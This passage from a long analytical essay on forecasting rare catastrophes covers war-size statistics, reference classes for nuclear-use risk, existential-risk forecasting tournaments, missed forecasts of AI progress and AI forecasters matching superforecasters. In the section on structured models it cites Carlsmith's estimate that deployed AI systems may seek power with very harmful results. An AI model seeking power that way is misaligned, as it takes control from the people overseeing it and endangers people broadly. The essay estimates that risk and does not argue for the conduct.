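The mean can't be infinite, because a war can't kill more people than exist. Yet the formula implies that one in 1,600 of the larger wars would cause over 8 billion battle deaths. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, adapted the methods for unlimited tails to respect this limit. They collected 565 conflicts since the year 1 with more than 3,000 casualties each, civilians included, and scaled the casualties to today's world population. They then used a logarithmic transformation that stretches sizes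 close to the whole population towards infinity and leaves smaller ones almost unchanged. They fitted the tail on the stretched scale and converted the result back, which gave a finite mean at least 1.5 times the average in the data.

Ancient death tolls are very uncertain. Cirillo and Taleb note that the 13 million deaths usually given for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China could be ten times too high. Their estimates of the tail hardly changed when they varied each toll between its lowest and highest estimates, so the finding that the tail is heavy is fairly secure. However, no conflict in the data killed more than 19% of humanity, so any estimate for a larger one is an extrapolation.

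### Is the peace since 1945 unusual?

No war since 1945 has been nearly as large as either world war. The historian John Gaddis called this period the "long peace", and many scholars believe the world has become less prone to great wars. If they are right, a forecast of the risk based on two centuries of data will be too high.

Clauset tested this idea by simulating histories in which the distribution of war sizes never changes. Each simulation kept the real starting years of the 95 wars but gave every war a size drawn at random from the 95 recorded sizes. Clauset counted wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths, the top quarter, as large. In the real record, 19 large wars began from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and ten of those began after 1913. Only five began from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

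A stretch of 64 years with five or fewer large wars appeared in 62% of the simulated histories. The violence before it was more unusual, since only 11% of the histories had ten or more large wars within 27 years. The 62% is high partly because it counts a quiet stretch anywhere in the 181 years. For a 64-year window fixed in advance, a constant rate would give 8.5 large wars on average, and five or fewer about 15% of the time. That probability is lower, but still far too high to justify rejecting a constant rate.

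To see how long the peace would have to last to be statistically unusual, Clauset continued the simulations beyond 2003 at the historical rate of new wars and extended the post-war pattern of one large war every 12.8 years. After about 100 more years, 95% of the simulated histories had more large wars than the extended pattern. Clauset first published this work in 2018, and its abstract, reproduced in Yirka (2018), *A statistical look at the probability of future major wars*, gives a range of 100 to 140 years. The time needed would have been a few decades shorter if there had been no large wars after 2003, but the war in Ukraine is already far above the threshold for a large war.

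In Pacific Standard's *War May Be Closer Than We Think*, Clauset said that nuclear weapons had evidently changed neither how often wars begin nor how large they become. Five large wars in 64 years are too few to support such a firm statement. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every 5.5 years to one every 40, so the record is compatible with both no change since 1939 and a sixfold fall. Clauset's chapter concludes more cautiously that a change may have happened but can't have been dramatic. However, the data allow a sixfold fall, which would surely be dramatic.

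Cirillo and Taleb also found no trend in the waiting times between very destructive conflicts, which seem to have followed a Poisson process over the last 500 years. Long waits are normal in such a process. Clauset's model gives a 43% chance per century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War, or one every 161 years on average. In a Poisson process with that average, 10% of waits would be shorter than 17 years, 60% would be longer than the 81 years since 1945, and 5% would be longer than 480 years.

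### The evidence for a change

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, studied the same 95 wars and reached a different conclusion. They found that if the distribution of battle deaths changed, the most likely date was 1950. Nygård told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the wars after the Korean War had killed a quarter as many people as those before it. Hjort added that the change might also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War.

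An earlier analysis by Hjort, published on a University of Oslo blog in 2018, shows how much such a break matters. Hjort searched the 51 wars above Clauset's threshold for the date that best separated larger wars from smaller ones, and found February 1965, early in the Vietnam War. The exponent was 1.451 for the 37 wars before that date and 1.927 for the 14 after it. The table shows what each exponent implies for a war that has passed 7,061 deaths.

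| Chance of reaching | Before 1965 (1.451) | Whole period (1.53) | After 1965 (1.927) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,610 deaths | 35% | 30% | 12% |
| 706,100 deaths | 13% | 8.7% | 1.4% |
| 7 million deaths | 4.4% | 2.6% | 0.17% |
| 70 million deaths | 1.6% | 0.76% | 0.02% |

The earlier and later exponents imply probabilities of a war with 70 million deaths that differ by a factor of 80. Even the later exponent is below 2, so the average number of deaths per war is not finite in the more peaceful era either.

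Hjort's comparison of the two periods gave a p-value of 0.007. But this treats 1965 as a date chosen in advance, when it was found by searching for a contrast between earlier and later wars. Two other checks in the same post allowed for a change at any date; one was not significant and the other had a p-value of 0.06. Slides from another University of Oslo talk report a significant change in the upper quartile of war sizes (p = 0.022) but none in the median.

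The two sides differ mainly in whether they assume that the process generating wars is constant. Clauset assumes by default that it is, and tests whether the number of large wars is unusual enough to reject that assumption. Nygård and colleagues test whether one distribution or two fits the data better, and they use wars of every size, so changes among the smaller wars can also count. Their method is more sensitive, but applying it to world wars requires assuming that the fitted curve holds far beyond the largest war since 1945. Several curves fit the post-war data about equally well and diverge widely past that point. Their results are therefore reasonable evidence that the larger wars have become less deadly, but much weaker evidence about the chance of another world war.

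Much of the argument also depends on a flawed list of wars. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel point out in *After the Hemoclysm* that, for the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the Correlates of War list of interstate wars includes a war only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. It has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and none in China before 1884. These gaps make the nineteenth century look too peaceful and hide any later decline. Project Mars, a newer database, lists 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 and shows the rate of new wars falling sharply after 1950. This strengthens the case that wars have become less frequent. But a drop in frequency alone reduces the risk of a catastrophic war only in proportion, whereas a steeper tail, in which a smaller share of wars become very large, could reduce it many times over.

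Some researchers also divide deaths by world population, which makes the decline look stronger. This sensibly measures one person's risk of dying in a war, but Clauset objects that it assumes a war in Yemen would become more violent if Canada's population doubled. Absolute numbers are the natural choice for forecasting a death toll.

### How wars become very large

Richardson's model describes the sizes of wars without explaining them. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) uses yearly death tolls from 1946 to 2008 to compare intense early fighting, unusual length and escalation as possible explanations for very large wars. A war's length explains little of its size. For example, the Ethiopian government's war with the Oromo Liberation Front had caused about 650 deaths after 25 years, while the Chinese civil war killed more than a million people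 in battle in the four years from 1946.

For each war, the researchers calculated an escalation factor λ from one year to the next:

deaths next year = λ × deaths this year.

In 44% of the civil-war cases, λ was exactly 1, partly because the register often divides a war's total evenly across its years. In the other cases, the fighting was about as likely to intensify as to subside. Each additional year of war carried about a 10% risk that the death toll would roughly double and a 1% risk that it would grow tenfold or more.

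Clauset and colleagues simulated civil wars by drawing a duration, a first-year death toll and a factor λ for each following year from the historical data. The simulated wars closely matched the real distribution of sizes. When they held λ at 1, they got too few wars with 1,000 to 100,000 deaths. Civil wars with more than about 500 deaths a year tend to de-escalate, which limits their final size. The data show no such tendency in large wars between states, perhaps because governments can conscript soldiers, raise taxes and bring in allies.

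The account of interstate wars is less secure, because only 18 of them lasted long enough to provide escalation factors. The researchers borrowed the factors from civil wars, multiplied the first-year tolls by 20, and got the best match by applying two factors per year. With so many adjustable choices, a good match shows that escalation could have produced the historical sizes, but other mechanisms might too. Still, the version without escalation failed to produce the largest wars.

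If this account is right, nobody can say much about a war's final size when it begins. For hypothetical civil wars in the United States, China, India and Nigeria, most of the model's forecasts lay between 1,000 and 1 million deaths. *Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars*, which covers individual violent events within conflicts since 1989, concludes that a conflict that has long had only small events can still produce a very large one.

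Forecasting escalation year by year would give a learned system many more cases to learn from than forecasting total deaths. The civil wars alone provide 1,415 escalation factors. But at a 1% risk, only about 14 of these would be tenfold increases, and errors in estimating the chance of such an increase multiply over successive escalations. If a system estimates that chance at half its true value, it will underestimate the probability of a path with three tenfold increases by a factor of eight.

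### Eighty-one years of evidence

Suppose one forecaster expects a war as deadly as the Second World War every 161 years on average, the rate in Clauset's model, and another expects one every 805 years. The first would have given a 60% chance of no such war in the 81 years since 1945, and the second a 90% chance. The absence of such a war therefore favours the second forecast by only 1.5 to 1. It would favour a forecast that such wars are impossible over the first by only 1.65 to 1. If the first forecaster is calibrated, the second's rate is five times too low, and the record since 1945 would not have revealed the error. The world would have to go about 600 years without a war of this size for the evidence to favour the second forecast over the first by 20 to 1.

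Data on smaller wars can help estimate the chance of the largest ones, but only if the sizes of both follow the same curve. Hjort's 14 wars after 1965 favour an exponent of 1.927 over 1.53 by about 6 to 1. This ratio overstates the evidence, because 1.927 was estimated from the same wars and 1965 was selected for the contrast between the wars before and after it. For a given rate of wars above 7,061 deaths, the choice between these exponents changes the chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War about twentyfold. A language model trained on every history of these wars still has only a few wars to learn from, and its forecast will depend heavily on whether it treats those before 1950 or 1965 as a fair guide to the next one.

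## Which past cases count: the choice of reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. Someone forecasting the next war, for example, has to decide whether the wars before 1965 are a fair guide to it. When an event has few or no precedents, this choice can affect the forecast more than anything in the data.

### One event, many frequencies

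The logician John Venn illustrated the problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) with an invented example. In it, nine out of ten Englishmen are worse off for living in Madeira, but nine out of ten people with tuberculosis are better off. John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis. Both frequencies can be true, but one is a reason for him to move to Madeira and the other is a reason not to. Smith also belongs to many other classes, such as those defined by his age, trade and family history.

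Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who defined probability as long-run frequency, proposed using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For Smith, that would be consumptive Englishmen in Madeira, if reliable statistics on them existed. But every added detail leaves fewer cases, and the statistics often become unreliable before the class closely resembles the case at hand. Hájek (2007), in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too*, argued that people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief face the same problem, because they have to decide which facts about a case should count when they ask which degrees of belief are reasonable.

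Political events have the same ambiguity. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on "Grexit", Greece's departure from the eurozone, which many people expected in 2015. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could count a departure as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion, and each class has its own frequency.

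Calibration can't show which reference class is right. In the earlier example of 1,000 country-years, one forecaster gave every country 1% and another gave each country either 4% or 0.25%. Both were perfectly calibrated, though they disagreed about every country. The forecaster who divided the countries more finely scored better, but that example had ten wars. With one event or none, scores can't show which forecaster's division is better.

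### The yearly chance of a nuclear attack

Consider the chance that someone will use a nuclear weapon in war next year. Nobody did so in the 81 years from 1946 to 2026. The raw frequency is therefore zero, which hardly anyone would accept as a forecast. Laplace's rule of succession avoids the zero by treating every yearly rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start and then updating on the record with Bayes' theorem. If the event happened in k years out of n, the estimate for the next year is

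(k + 1) / (n + 2).

With k = 0 and n = 81, this gives 1/83, or about 1.2%. The rule works as if we had seen two extra years, one with a nuclear attack and one without. Since the real record contains no attack, the 1 in the numerator comes entirely from the extra year with an attack.

Statisticians often prefer the Jeffreys prior, a different starting assumption that puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. It adds half a year with the event and half a year without it to the record, so the estimate becomes 0.5/82, or about 0.6%. The two standard assumptions give estimates that differ by a factor of two, and neither assumption is based on evidence about nuclear weapons.

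The record could also start in 1945, which gives one year of use in 82 and an estimate of 2/84, or about 2.4%. It seems wrong to leave out the only year in which the event occurred. But neither Japan nor anyone who might have retaliated on its behalf had nuclear weapons, so 1945 may belong to a class of situations that ended when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. However, most countries still have no nuclear weapons, and a nuclear state could attack one of them.

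A much wider class would be the use of any weapon that most governments consider unacceptable. Armies used chemical weapons in at least 20 of the 112 years from 1915 to 2026, including during the First World War, the Iran–Iraq War and the Syrian civil war.

| Record | Starting assumption | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear use in 81 years | Jeffreys | 0.6% |
| No nuclear use in 81 years | Laplace | 1.2% |
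| One year of nuclear use in 82 | Laplace | 2.4% |
| Twenty years of chemical use in 112 | Laplace | 18% |

Few people would choose the last row, because nuclear weapons do far more damage and invite far worse retaliation. That is a good reason, but it comes from knowledge about the weapons, not from the frequencies.

All these classes treat years as roughly alike, but the danger is probably concentrated in crises between nuclear states. A list limited to confrontations in which forces fought or went on high alert might have ten entries since 1949, from Cuba in 1962 to the strikes between India and Pakistan in May 2025. None led to nuclear use, so Laplace's rule gives a 1/12 (8.3%) chance that the next such crisis will. A looser list with forty entries gives 1/42 (2.4%).

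The yearly risk comes out about the same whether the list has ten crises or forty. Ten crises in the 77 years since 1949 is 0.13 a year, which at 8.3% each gives a risk of 1.1% a year. Forty crises is 0.52 a year, which at 2.4% each gives 1.2%. A longer list raises the estimated frequency of crises and lowers the risk of each in about the same proportion. But a government in the middle of a crisis wants to know the risk from that crisis, and the estimate could be 2.4% or 8.3% depending on what counts as a crisis.

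### Averaging, regression and structured models

Averaging over the classes doesn't avoid the choice between them, because someone still has to decide how much weight each class gets. The four estimates in the table have an ordinary average of 5.7%, most of which comes from chemical weapons. Averaging on the log-odds scale, as some AI forecasters do with their repeated runs, gives 2.5%. Both averages weight the classes equally, though it would be sensible to give less weight to a class that few people would choose. Repeated runs of a language model don't solve the problem either, since they may all use the same familiar class.

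Regression and other learned models go further by using the data to choose the class. A decision tree, the building block of a random forest, does this explicitly. The algorithm splits past cases by whichever feature best separates war from peace, then splits the resulting groups again. Its forecast for a new case is the share of wars in the group that case falls into. A random forest averages hundreds of such trees. Where events are plentiful, as with monthly battle deaths, this solves Reichenbach's problem, because modelers can discard splits that don't help on unseen data.

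Letting an algorithm choose the reference class fails when the record has no events to separate. A decision tree trained to predict nuclear use from the years since 1945 would make no splits, and would put every year into one group with a frequency of zero. The designers also choose which features the algorithm is given, so they make part of the choice of class before any learning starts.

A structured model breaks the event into steps, each with its own reference class. For nuclear use, one might multiply the yearly rate of crises, the share of crises in which both sides' forces fight, and the chance of nuclear use once they do. Past crises can be used to estimate the first two numbers, but none led to nuclear use, so the model doesn't remove the uncertainty about the third. It does show where that uncertainty is, and a government can update the first two numbers as events unfold.

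When a forecast multiplies several probabilities, small errors in each can add up to a large error in the result. Hadshar, summarising forecasts of AI risk with the Forecasting Research Institute, cites a structured estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith for the period to 2070. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that AI systems capable of strategic planning will be developed, 80% that there will be strong incentives to deploy them, 40% that systems that don't seek power will be much harder to build than ones that do, and 65% that some deployed systems will seek power with very harmful results. The product is about 14%. Raising each probability by ten percentage points gives 25%, and lowering each by ten gives 6%. Few people could be confident that their estimates on such questions are accurate to within ten points.

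### When the argument may be wrong

A structured model can also produce extremely small probabilities, and these need a different kind of correction. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, discussed physicists' arguments that the Large Hadron Collider could not destroy the Earth. If A stands for the argument being sound and X for the catastrophe, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

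Suppose an argument puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but one in 1,000 such arguments contains a serious mistake, and the risk would be 1% if this one did. The chance that the argument is mistaken and the catastrophe happens is then 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. This is 10,000 times the argument's own estimate, so that estimate has almost no effect on the total risk. Even if reviewers reduced the chance of a mistake to one in 100,000, the total would still be about a hundred times the original estimate.

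With the same numbers, a forecast of 1.2% stays at 1.2%. The correction matters when an estimate is smaller than the chance that the model is mistaken multiplied by the risk if it is. When a model trained on peaceful countries assigns war a probability of one in a billion, most of the real risk comes from the possibility that the model has left something out.

The formula does not give the probability of a mistake, or the size of the risk if there is one. One could count how often similar arguments have failed, but this again requires deciding which arguments are similar.

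### The persuasion tournament

When no reference class seems good enough, researchers can ask people for their judgement instead. The largest attempt to do this for extreme risks is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war. They made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams and wrote down their reasons, with prizes for persuading others.

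Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions. This method rewards participants for predicting what the other forecasters will say. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts in the AI rows are the AI specialists.

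| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9.05% | 20% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

Superforecasters also gave a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, or about 0.05% a year. Laplace's rule gives a 1.2% annual chance of any nuclear use. Together, these estimates imply that about one use in 23 would kill a tenth of humanity. The estimates are at least compatible, but forecasts like these can't be checked much further.

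*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The institute later brought together 22 people with opposed opinions on AI. One group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the other put it at 0.12%. The participants searched for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might change their minds. The best one they found would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

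Participants who were good at reciprocal scoring, which means predicting other people's forecasts, tended to give lower estimates of risk. According to Hadshar, the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.088%, against 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. This would be a reason to prefer the lower figure if people who predict others' forecasts well also predict the future well. But superforecasters did better than experts on reciprocal scoring because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and they are a small community who have often discussed these questions with each other.

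How a question is asked can matter more than who answers it. The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, they gave people examples of low-probability events and asked for odds as "1 in X" instead of a percentage. The estimates fell by about six orders of magnitude, which turns 5% into about one in 20 million. Both the examples and the format changed, so either could have caused the drop. People may treat 1% as the smallest percentage available, while one in 20 sounds alarmingly high next to the odds of an asteroid strike.

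Superforecasters are more used to small probabilities, and most of the experts had already thought about the subject, so the effect on them was probably smaller. But even an effect a thousandth as large would change an estimate by a factor of 1,000. An estimate of 0.1% for a rare catastrophe may therefore partly reflect how the question was asked.

### Are such numbers fit for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who found data leakage in the civil war studies, conclude from this kind of evidence that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They argue that a policy restricting people's freedom, such as a ban on the open release of AI models, is legitimate only if the government can justify it to the people it restricts. A probability used to support such a policy therefore needs a justification that a sceptic could accept. They see three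 possible sources for that justification: past frequencies, a theory, or the judgement of people with a good record.

A common reply is that governments can't avoid such estimates, because treating a risk as negligible is also a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make a claim about the same unmeasured risk, since they think restricting AI development would probably increase it. They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That may be right as a political principle, but it concerns who has to provide the evidence, not how large the risk is.

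They argue that extinction from AI has no useful reference class from which to take a frequency. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but we can't infer from any of them whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that no class fits perfectly and that some only fit better than others. Their objection therefore applies in part to nuclear war, which governments have planned for over decades on the basis of one year of use. But the reference classes for nuclear war gave estimates within a factor of four of each other once chemical weapons were excluded. AI has no comparable set of classes, so the premise that it lacks a useful one holds up fairly well.

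They argue against relying on theory by contrasting AI with asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to large ones, and can use data from nuclear tests to work out how much dust would ruin harvests worldwide. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable evidence. Structured estimates such as Carlsmith's partly answer this objection, since they let critics say which step they reject, but the numbers for the steps are still judgements.

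That leaves judgement, and opinions differ widely. In the tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a graph. The decision may not depend on who is right, provided the true figure lies somewhere in the range of opinion. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is almost 90 times their estimate for extinction from natural causes, and both groups would have given AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing such risks. But Narayanan and Kapoor think even the superforecasters' estimates may be far too high.

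Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't tell us whom to believe, because overestimating very small risks barely worsens a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reports the true probability, and the other does the same except that it reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They calculate that if the two forecast different sets of events, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for the truthful one to have a 95% chance of a better log score. With the Brier score, each would have to make about a trillion.

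These totals are so large because the forecasters answer different questions, so one of them can score better simply by drawing easier ones. If they answer the same questions, their scores are identical wherever the true probability is above 1%, and most of the noise disappears. With a floor of ε = 0.01, the truthful forecaster's average advantage on the log score is ε²/4 per question, and the variance of the difference is also about ε²/4. A 95% chance of finishing ahead requires an average lead of about 1.645 standard errors, so the number of questions is roughly

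1.645² × (ε²/4) / (ε²/4)² = 10.8 / ε²,

or a little over 100,000. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, somewhat more than a thousand are enough. Bigger errors show up sooner still. If one forecaster gives 1% and another gives one in a million to each of 300 independent events, and none of them happens, the record favours the lower forecast by 20 to 1.

Someone who can collect hundreds of comparable events can detect overestimated tail risks. Nobody can do this for human extinction, and a good score on other rare events might not carry over. Narayanan and Kapoor also make this point, using the example of an election expert who suddenly predicts an alien landing. Their conclusion about track records therefore still holds, but mainly because there is no reference class, and much less because of the scoring rules.

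They also suspect that the estimates are biased upwards, for two reasons. The first is plausible: people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI researchers or to take up forecasting. The second is weaker. They argue that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of its range, because the log score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero if the event happens. But the forecaster should report the average. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% should say about 0.5%. That is higher than 0.1%, the middle of the range on a log scale, but it is calibrated, because if many such cases came up, about 0.5% of them would happen.

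Finally, the forecaster's reasoning may be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who holds that the chance of such an error often dominates the estimate for unlikely but very harmful events, as in the formula above. They add that no model can calculate the chance that it is itself mistaken, so anyone who follows Bostrom's advice has to guess. This seems correct, and it applies equally to very low estimates. It is a reason to distrust precise numbers, whether high or low, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation that governments choose policies that would help across a range of risk estimates.

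### AI progress, where familiar classes failed

Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores, because these resolve quickly and often. Those forecasts have since given one of the clearest examples of good forecasters relying on the wrong past cases. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checked the 38 tournament questions whose answers were known. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

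The same happened with a harder target. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven famous unsolved problems, the Millennium Prize problems. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. In September OpenAI used an AI system to solve one, proving that the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids break down in some cases, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported.

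*A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the Forecasting Research Institute's interview with Dan Mayland, illustrates the reference classes that forecasters had to choose from. People had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in the 25 years since the prizes were announced, which suggests a 4% chance of a solution each year. Mayland preferred to count from when the problems first arose, on average about a century ago. One solution in a combined seven centuries of work gives a 0.9% chance each year that one of the remaining six will be solved. Forecasters could also use AI's scores on mathematics tests, but Mayland did not know how relevant these were to problems that need years of thought.

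His forecast moved most in response to a statement in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one. The forecaster settled on 40% by 2030, twice the median of about 20% among both the experts and the superforecasters on the institute's panel. Hassabis's estimate of mid-2026 was off by only a few months, although a rival company solved one first.

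The wording of a question can affect a forecast as much as the choice of reference class. Mayland gave 2% for a solution by 2027 because the panel's question required recognition by the Clay Institute, which waits at least two years after publication. Under that requirement, the Navier–Stokes result could not have counted in 2026. Some low forecasts for Millennium problems may therefore have reflected the institute's rules more than doubts about AI.

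That excuse doesn't explain the many other forecasts that were too low, which Todd (2026) collects in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize-type problem around 2054. Todd forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That was higher than most people's forecasts, but the actual score was 94% by September. Company leaders were the main exception, and were only slightly too optimistic.

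Todd blames these errors partly on the choice of reference class. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new trend then continued. Historians of war must also decide whether the years before 1965 still count, but AI forecasters learned within 18 months that they had chosen badly.

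Forecasting habits may have made this worse. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, warned that expecting slow change works well for short-run questions but could be a bad rule over longer periods. In the tournament, a forecast of "no change" did better than the typical individual forecaster on the 38 questions, partly because many of the questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen. People who learn from such questions will find that predicting little change is usually right, and an AI forecaster trained on them would learn the same thing.

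### What a single miss can show

Taken alone, the 5% forecast for a Millennium problem proves little, since forecasters answer hundreds of questions and people mainly remember the embarrassing forecasts. If a rival forecaster had said 50%, the outcome would be 10-to-1 evidence in the rival's favour, but the rest of their records could easily outweigh it.

Several misses in the same direction are stronger evidence than one, but the four AI benchmark results in the tournament shared a cause, faster progress in AI. Someone who was wrong about that would probably have been wrong about all four, so the evidence is closer to one large miss than to four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about one in 32,000 and the experts' to one in 500, a ratio of 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. The 3.7-to-1 ratio from the olympiad question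 alone is probably more accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute found, however, that the participants had been too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Raising every forecast of technological change would therefore have corrected the AI forecasts but made the climate forecasts worse.

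Good calibration overall doesn't rule out systematic errors in particular areas. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as forecast, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically too high or too low.

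The misses on AI matter for the tournament's estimates of catastrophe. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, but at 1% if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrived by 2070. If they underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve, their overall estimate of the risk was too low by their own reasoning, by up to a factor of about four. The resolved questions don't show whether the 1% is a good estimate, because the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions and their views on long-run risks.

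Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had anticipated this difficulty before the tournament, warning in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy is slow for extreme risks and that good short-run stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

### Forecasts of human-caused epidemics

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic, possibly deliberate, with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if a language model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, and fell back to 0.4% if governments and companies also adopted safeguards that included screening orders for synthetic DNA.

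Most of the experts did not expect an AI to pass that test until after 2030, but a model that the institute had tested in 2025 passed it. By the experts' own conditional forecasts, the risk without new safeguards was therefore five times their earlier estimate. This correction was possible because the experts had been asked for a conditional forecast. A single overall number would have hidden their mistaken assumption about AI.

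The base rate depends on disputed history. Many researchers suspect that the influenza pandemic of 1977 came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, because the virus was so similar to strains from the 1950s. The pandemic probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. The origin of Covid-19 is also in dispute. The number of human-caused epidemics of this size since 1945 could therefore be zero, one or two, for which Laplace's rule gives 1.2%, 2.4% or 3.6% a year. The experts' 0.3% is lower than all three. If we count only deliberate attacks, the number is zero, and the only event in the numerator is again the imaginary one that Laplace's rule adds.

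Past cases are also a better guide to accidents than to attacks. Laboratory accidents may continue at about the same rate if safety practices stay the same, but an attacker can choose a method with no precedent, which puts the attack outside the reference class. An estimate that combines the two could be calibrated for accidents but badly wrong about attacks.

Waiting ten years would hardly test these forecasts. The chance of no such epidemic in a decade is 97% at 0.3% a year and 86% at 1.5% a year, so a decade without one would favour the lower figure by only 1.13 to 1.

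## What AI forecasters do at low probabilities and in the tails

By late 2026, the best AI forecasters had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on typical forecasting tournament questions. Most of these questions are about ordinary events, and the evidence of parity is average scores across all of them.

### Parity and its critics

The best-known finding of parity between AI systems and superforecasters comes from ForecastBench, which asks two kinds of question. A program generates dataset questions from conflict records, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and more often concern one-off events. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the top system in July 2026 came from Cassi AI. A test of whether it was as accurate as superforecasters gave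 a p-value of 0.41, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These values are too high to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't prove it. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a seasonal Cup in which people and AI systems answer about fifty questions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that humans took the first two places in the spring 2026 Cup and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. By 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. In the more careful contest between teams of professionals and bots, Wilson reports that the professionals' lead fell from 20 points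 per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, objects that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with human forecasts from July 2024. Its *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters in that comparison worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams do better than individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

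The second objection is that the systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters these prices, and the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the prices. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than submitting the price unchanged would have, and none did significantly better after correction for multiple comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who also saw the prices, came closest.

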